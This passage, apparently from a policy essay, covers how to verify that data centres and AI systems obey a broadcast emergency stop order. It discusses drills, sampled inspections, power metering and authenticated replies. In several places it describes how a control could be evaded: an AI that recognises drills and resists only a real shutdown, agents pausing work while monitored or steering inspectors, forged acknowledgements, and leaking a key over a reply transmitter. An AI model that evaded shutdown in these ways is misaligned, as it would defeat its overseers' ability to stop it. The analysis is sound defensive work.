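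Each operator has to pass its results to the operator of the grid above it, which checks whether they are plausible. The national transmission grid operators then report to the regulator and the economics ministry by 30 November each year, according to their *Guidelines Contrabillity Check in accordance with § 12 para. 2 d EnWG*.

The plausibility check would be worth copying. A plant owner could falsely report that output had dropped to zero, but the upstream operator can in principle compare the report with the power flowing through its own lines. For a data centre drill, the electricity supplier could do the same, provided somebody checks that the site hasn't switched to its generators. The check is also useful only if the equipment is working hard at the time. A solar park produces nothing at night whether or not it has acted on the command, and if an idle AI server stays idle, that doesn't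 show it received the command.

### Why a drill may not predict an emergency

American stations knew the date and minute of the November test two months ahead, so their engineers had time to check antennas and update software. FEMA also had a backup date in case conditions on the first were unsuitable. A real stop order might come at night, during a storm, when half the staff can't reach the building and someone is jamming the frequency.

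The sender can make drills more realistic by choosing the time at random and telling nobody at the site. Unannounced drills disrupt customers more, because the operator can't move their work elsewhere first. Still, if a server restarts promptly, a ten-minute stop every month adds up to only two hours of downtime a year.

Making drills more realistic won't solve the problem of an AI system that recognises them. Such a system could let itself be shut down every month, learn which breaker opens and how long the receiver takes, and resist only the real order. An operator who dislikes the rule could fit a bypass switch and leave it off until an emergency. It helps if drills use the same message format as real orders and the AI system can't interfere with the cut-off device, but no number of successful drills can show how an adversary will behave when more is at stake.

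Receivers also deteriorate between drills. Suppose again that an antenna breaks once in ten years on average, and that nobody notices until the next drill, when staff repair it at once. With yearly drills, a broken antenna goes unrepaired for six months on average, so about 5 percent of antennas are out of action at any time. Monthly drills cut this to about 0.4 percent. To keep it at the 2 percent assumed earlier for receivers that can't respond, the sender would need a drill roughly every five months, before counting other faults such as old keys. Each receiver should sign its own report, because otherwise an agent in the operator's network could report success for a receiver that no longer works.

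### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can find faults that don't appear in drill reports. They can follow the wire from the receiver to the breaker, check which key the receiver holds, and send a test order and watch whether the servers shut down. They can't visit every site, but they can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the whole fleet's failure rate.

If a share *f* of receivers would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all work is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the inspectors can't yet rule out with 95 percent confidence. For small *f*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 inspections without a failure support a failure rate below 1 percent, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1 percent. (The requirement of 2,995 successes for a rocket's receiver came from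 the same calculation.)

Inspectors will usually find some failures, which raises the limit.

| Failures found | Upper limit after 300 inspections | Upper limit after 3,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

An inspector who can inspect two sites a day would need 150 working days for the smaller sample and 1,500 for the larger. Thirty inspectors could finish the smaller one in a week.

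A limit of 1 percent still allows 100 failures among 10,000 receivers, and ruling out the last few by sampling requires inspecting almost every receiver. If exactly one receiver in 10,000 is faulty, inspectors who visit *n* of them at random will miss it with probability 1 − *n*/10,000, so they would have to visit 9,500 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If an AI agent needs only one surviving server, a random sample can't provide reassurance, and it would be better to inspect every site powerful enough to run the agent.

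The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every fault they meet. If they miss one fault in five, the limit after 300 clean inspections rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent. The operator should not learn of the visit until the inspector arrives. The sender should draw the sample with dice or an offline computer, because an agent that could influence the draw would steer inspectors towards sites in good order.

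### Why volunteers can't replace the sample

Asking operators to send in their own results would be much cheaper, but it would underestimate the failure rate if operators with faulty receivers were less likely to reply. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 receivers are faulty, and that 10 percent of operators with working receivers reply, compared with 1 percent of those with faulty ones. The sender would get about 950 good reports and five bad ones, and would estimate the failure rate at 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent. Collecting ten times as many replies in the same proportions would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

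Mobile-phone alerts are also one-way broadcasts, so surveys of them face this problem too. In 2022 the FCC and 37 emergency agencies ran 38 local tests in which the alert contained a link to a survey. Almost 12,000 responses came in, according to the FCC's *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023), but members of the public who didn't get the alert never saw the link. The agencies had therefore trained volunteers, placed them inside the target areas, and given them a separate link for reporting that nothing had arrived. Of 518 such volunteers, 91.1 percent got the alert, close to the 89.8 percent in a similar exercise in 2021. Their reports were more useful for measuring missed alerts than the thousands of responses made through the alert itself. But the volunteers weren't a random sample of the public, since they had agreed beforehand to watch for a message.

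In the same exercise, the FCC wanted to know whether phones just outside a target area would suppress the alert, as newer models should. Of 56 such phones, 32.1 percent showed nothing, but the FCC couldn't tell whether a phone had suppressed the alert or never received it. Inside the target areas, 8.6 percent of comparable phones also showed nothing, so the true suppression rate was probably closer to a quarter. The difficulty of telling suppression from non-receipt would also affect stop orders.

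RAND ran a much larger survey, sponsored by FEMA, after the nationwide phone test of October 2023. It collected more than 80,000 responses within hours and found that about 91 percent of adults with working mobile phones had received the alert, according to the podcast The Alerting Authority. CTA (2023), an association of electronics companies, surveyed adults about the same test and put the figure at 95 percent. In a random sample of 80,000, chance would shift the result by only about 0.2 points, so an even larger survey wouldn't resolve the difference. CTA counted people who "received/heard" the alert on their phone, which may be a looser standard, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. New York City's emergency department also asked 1.18 million subscribers about the test, and 1,405 replied. That response rate of 0.12 percent makes it hard to interpret the 5.8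 percent who said they got nothing.

### Estimating an audience from people who leave

During the Cold War, Western stations broadcast to the Soviet Union but couldn't conduct surveys there, so Radio Liberty, now part of RFE/RL, commissioned interviews with Soviet citizens travelling abroad. Independent research institutes completed over 50,000 of these interviews between 1972 and 1990, conducting them so as not to favour any one station. *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (Parta, 2007) describes the results.

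People whom the Soviet authorities allowed to travel weren't typical of the population, so the researchers used a computer simulation developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the audience at home. The basic idea behind such corrections is weighting, which means counting each group in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose graduates make up 60 percent of travellers but only 20 percent of the population, and 30 percent of graduates listen, compared with 10 percent of everybody else. The interviews would give a raw figure of 22 percent, and weighting would lower it to 14 percent.

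The estimates put the weekly audience in 1973–74 at 19 percent for Voice of America and 9 percent for Radio Liberty. By 1977–78 these had fallen to 15 and 4 percent, and Radio Liberty then recovered to 7. Each estimate used between 2,200 and 2,900 interviews. Parta warns, however, that the method could show trends with high confidence only from the late 1970s, after the researchers had found a wider range of travellers and refined the simulation. Some of the earlier decline may therefore not be real.

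According to Parta, in *Under the Radar*, about a third of Soviet urban adults listened to Western radio. Parta directed this research for many years and isn't a neutral judge of it, but evidence from the Soviet archives, presented in 2004, largely confirmed that the audience had been large. *Audience Research in Extremis* (2011) reports that surveys inside the country, before and after the Soviet Union broke up, also supported what it calls a second-best approach.

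A company with servers in a country that has shut off its internet could copy the method by questioning drivers, contractors and airline passengers as they leave. These travellers could say whether the station was audible in their town, but few would know whether a breaker had opened. Weighting can correct only for differences the researchers know about. The Soviet surveys also took years to become reliable, so interviews with travellers are better for planning a station's coverage than for deciding what to do on the second day of a blackout.

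### Watching for the effect

On 21 July 2023, a series of commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft could no longer receive commands or send back data, according to the *NASA Mission Update* (2023) from JPL, which runs the mission. By 1 August controllers had detected its carrier signal, which was too faint to contain readable data but showed that the spacecraft was still operating. They then used a powerful transmitter in Canberra to "shout" a command to turn the antenna back. KTVZ reported that the team thought this had a "low probability" of working. The command took 18.5 hours to travel 19.9 billion kilometres, and a reply would take just as long, so controllers had to wait 37 hours to find out whether it had worked. Data began to arrive on 4 August.

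The returning data were strong evidence that Voyager 2 had carried out the command, because nothing else was likely to turn the antenna that day. The spacecraft automatically resets its orientation several times a year, but the next reset wasn't due until 15 October. If the controllers had sent the command just before that reset, the return of data would have been very weak evidence that the command had worked.

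An AI system may go quiet in a blackout for many reasons. Suppose the sender thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a site obeyed, and that 40 percent of sites that didn't obey would have lost power anyway. If the site is dark, the chance that it obeyed is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 96 percent. Knowing when the site went dark can make the estimate more certain. If only 1 percent of sites would have gone dark by coincidence in the minute after the broadcast, the chance that a site that went dark in that minute obeyed is 99.9 percent. The sender should therefore arrange for electricity companies to record power use every minute and keep the records through a blackout.

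Power readings are much better at showing that a large site has mostly stopped than that it has stopped completely. A server with eight AI chips can run a powerful model while drawing roughly 10 kilowatts. In a 20-megawatt data centre, that is 0.05 percent of the load, which is easy to miss among the power used by lights and cooling pumps. A meter on the grid connection also falls to zero when the site switches to its generators, even if the servers keep running. An agent that expected to be watched could pause its work until officials stopped monitoring it.

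Network traffic and public services are useful signs of receipt only when the network is up. If the network is completely disconnected for containment, there is no traffic to watch, and nobody outside can tell whether a chatbot has stopped or just lost its connection. Robotaxis are easier to check, because a police officer can see whether a car is moving.

### Adding a return path

Distress beacons on ships and aircraft worked in one direction for decades. The beacon transmitted, satellites relayed the signal to rescue services, and survivors couldn't tell whether anyone had noticed. Since 2020, Galileo has offered a return link. Once the system has located a beacon, Galileo's satellites include a short acknowledgement with the beacon's identity number in their navigation signal, and a compatible beacon shows its user that the acknowledgement has arrived. This confirms that the system has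 detected and located the beacon, but not that a rescue team has set out.

Galileo's engineers added the acknowledgement without replacing the original route. They sent it over a broadcast that already covered the world, and older beacons still work without it. A stop-order system could likewise begin as a one-way broadcast and gain replies later, at the sites where they matter most. Adding replies would be harder in one respect, because they have to travel from many small transmitters to one sender, whereas Galileo sends acknowledgements from a few satellites to many small receivers.

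A reply needs 13 bytes for the site's address, the order's sequence number, the time and a code for the breaker's position. A 16-byte tag to authenticate it brings the total to 29 bytes. Each site can compute the tag with its own secret key, shared with the order's sender, so a thief who extracts that key can forge replies from that site only. Including the sequence number stops an operator from passing off the acknowledgement of last month's drill as a reply to a new order.

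Several routes could carry such a message when the internet is down:

- Satellite messaging services can handle it easily, and the site will already have a roof antenna position. The service's own ground stations have to survive the blackout, so the sender should know where they are and what they are connected to.
- A shortwave reply needs no company in between. At 75 bits per second it takes about three seconds, so 10,000 sites sharing one frequency would need 8.6 hours, and each would have to wait its turn to avoid drowning out the others.
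- If some telephones work, the receiver can display an eight-digit code calculated from its key, the order number and the breaker's position, and a member of staff can read it out. Someone guessing would have one chance in 100 million.
- A courier can carry the same code on paper. This may take a day or more, but a courier who is allowed inside can also look at the breaker.

Satellite and shortwave replies require a transmitter at each site, which removes one of the main containment advantages of one-way broadcast. An agent that took over a 75-bit-per-second transmitter couldn't use it to escape, since sending a 500-gigabyte model would take about 1,700 years, but it could send a 32-byte password or key to an accomplice in less than four seconds. The transmitter should therefore accept input only from the receiver and the breaker's sensor, over wires that the AI servers can't reach, and send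 one message of fixed length for each order.

A forged acknowledgement would do more harm than a missing one. If no reply arrives, the sender can put the site on the list for inspection, but a false reply keeps a running system off that list. An operator wouldn't have to break the cryptography to cheat. Holding a magnet against the breaker's sensor might make a genuine device report that the breaker had opened when it hadn't. Random visits would still be necessary to catch this, even at sites that always reply.

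If a satellite transmitter costs $1,500 to install and $200 a year to run, equipping 10,000 sites would cost $15 million, plus $2 million a year. By comparison, 300 inspections at $1,000 each would cost $300,000. If a few hundred sites hold most of the computing power, it seems sensible to give them return paths and rely on drills and random inspections for the rest. The sender shouldn't use replies from the large sites to estimate how many small sites received the broadcast, because large sites have engineers on duty all night and better-maintained equipment.
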